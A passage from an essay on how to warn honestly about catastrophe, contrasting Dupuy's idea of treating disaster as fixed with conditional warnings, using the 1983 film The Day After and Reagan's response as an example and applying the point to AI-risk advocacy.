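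When a group prophesies to itself, the prophecy is honest because everyone knows they have only agreed to treat the future as fixed. Dupuy says that predicting the future and choosing it as a goal then coincide, although the two attitudes still contradict each other. People follow many conventions that they know they made up. For example, they drive on the right because others do, and anyone who drives on the left will soon be in danger.

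A convention of treating a catastrophe as real has no such support. A member who privately still thinks the catastrophe is only possible loses nothing, and nobody else can tell. The group would have to rely on what its members do, such as pausing or admitting inspectors, and it could agree on those actions without the convention.

People can also take a catastrophe seriously when they know it is fictional. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war in Kansas, made the disaster as vivid as Anders's Noah did, without deceiving anyone. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983. It ended with a notice that a real war would probably be worse and expressed the hope that the film would inspire people to prevent one. President Reagan, who had seen it early, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

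The film also shows that a vivid warning does little to determine the response. Reagan concluded in his diary that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. That same month, the new American missiles arrived in West Germany on schedule. Four years later he signed the treaty that removed them, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, and nobody can say how much the film contributed.

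A conditional warning about AI can be this vivid and still be honest. For example, an advocate could say that, with present safeguards and at the present pace, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 30 percent, that an agreement to limit the largest training runs would cut it to 5 percent, and that no such agreement exists. Listeners would then know how worried to be and what would help.

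Such a warning won't move everyone. It gives companies no reason to trust their rivals, and percentages have less force than a man in sackcloth. But the warner can tell a story as well as give the numbers, and can do both without claiming that the future is fixed.

Dupuy's picture may be most useful after a warning has succeeded. Once governments have agreed to limits, people who heard "unless we act" may conclude that they have acted and the danger is over. Dupuy's doomsayer would tell them that fate may forget about them for a very long time, "but not forever". He fears outcomes like that of the missile treaty, which worked for three decades before both sides gave it up. People who give conditional warnings can also guard against this complacency, by saying that the risk will stay lower only as long as the limits last.
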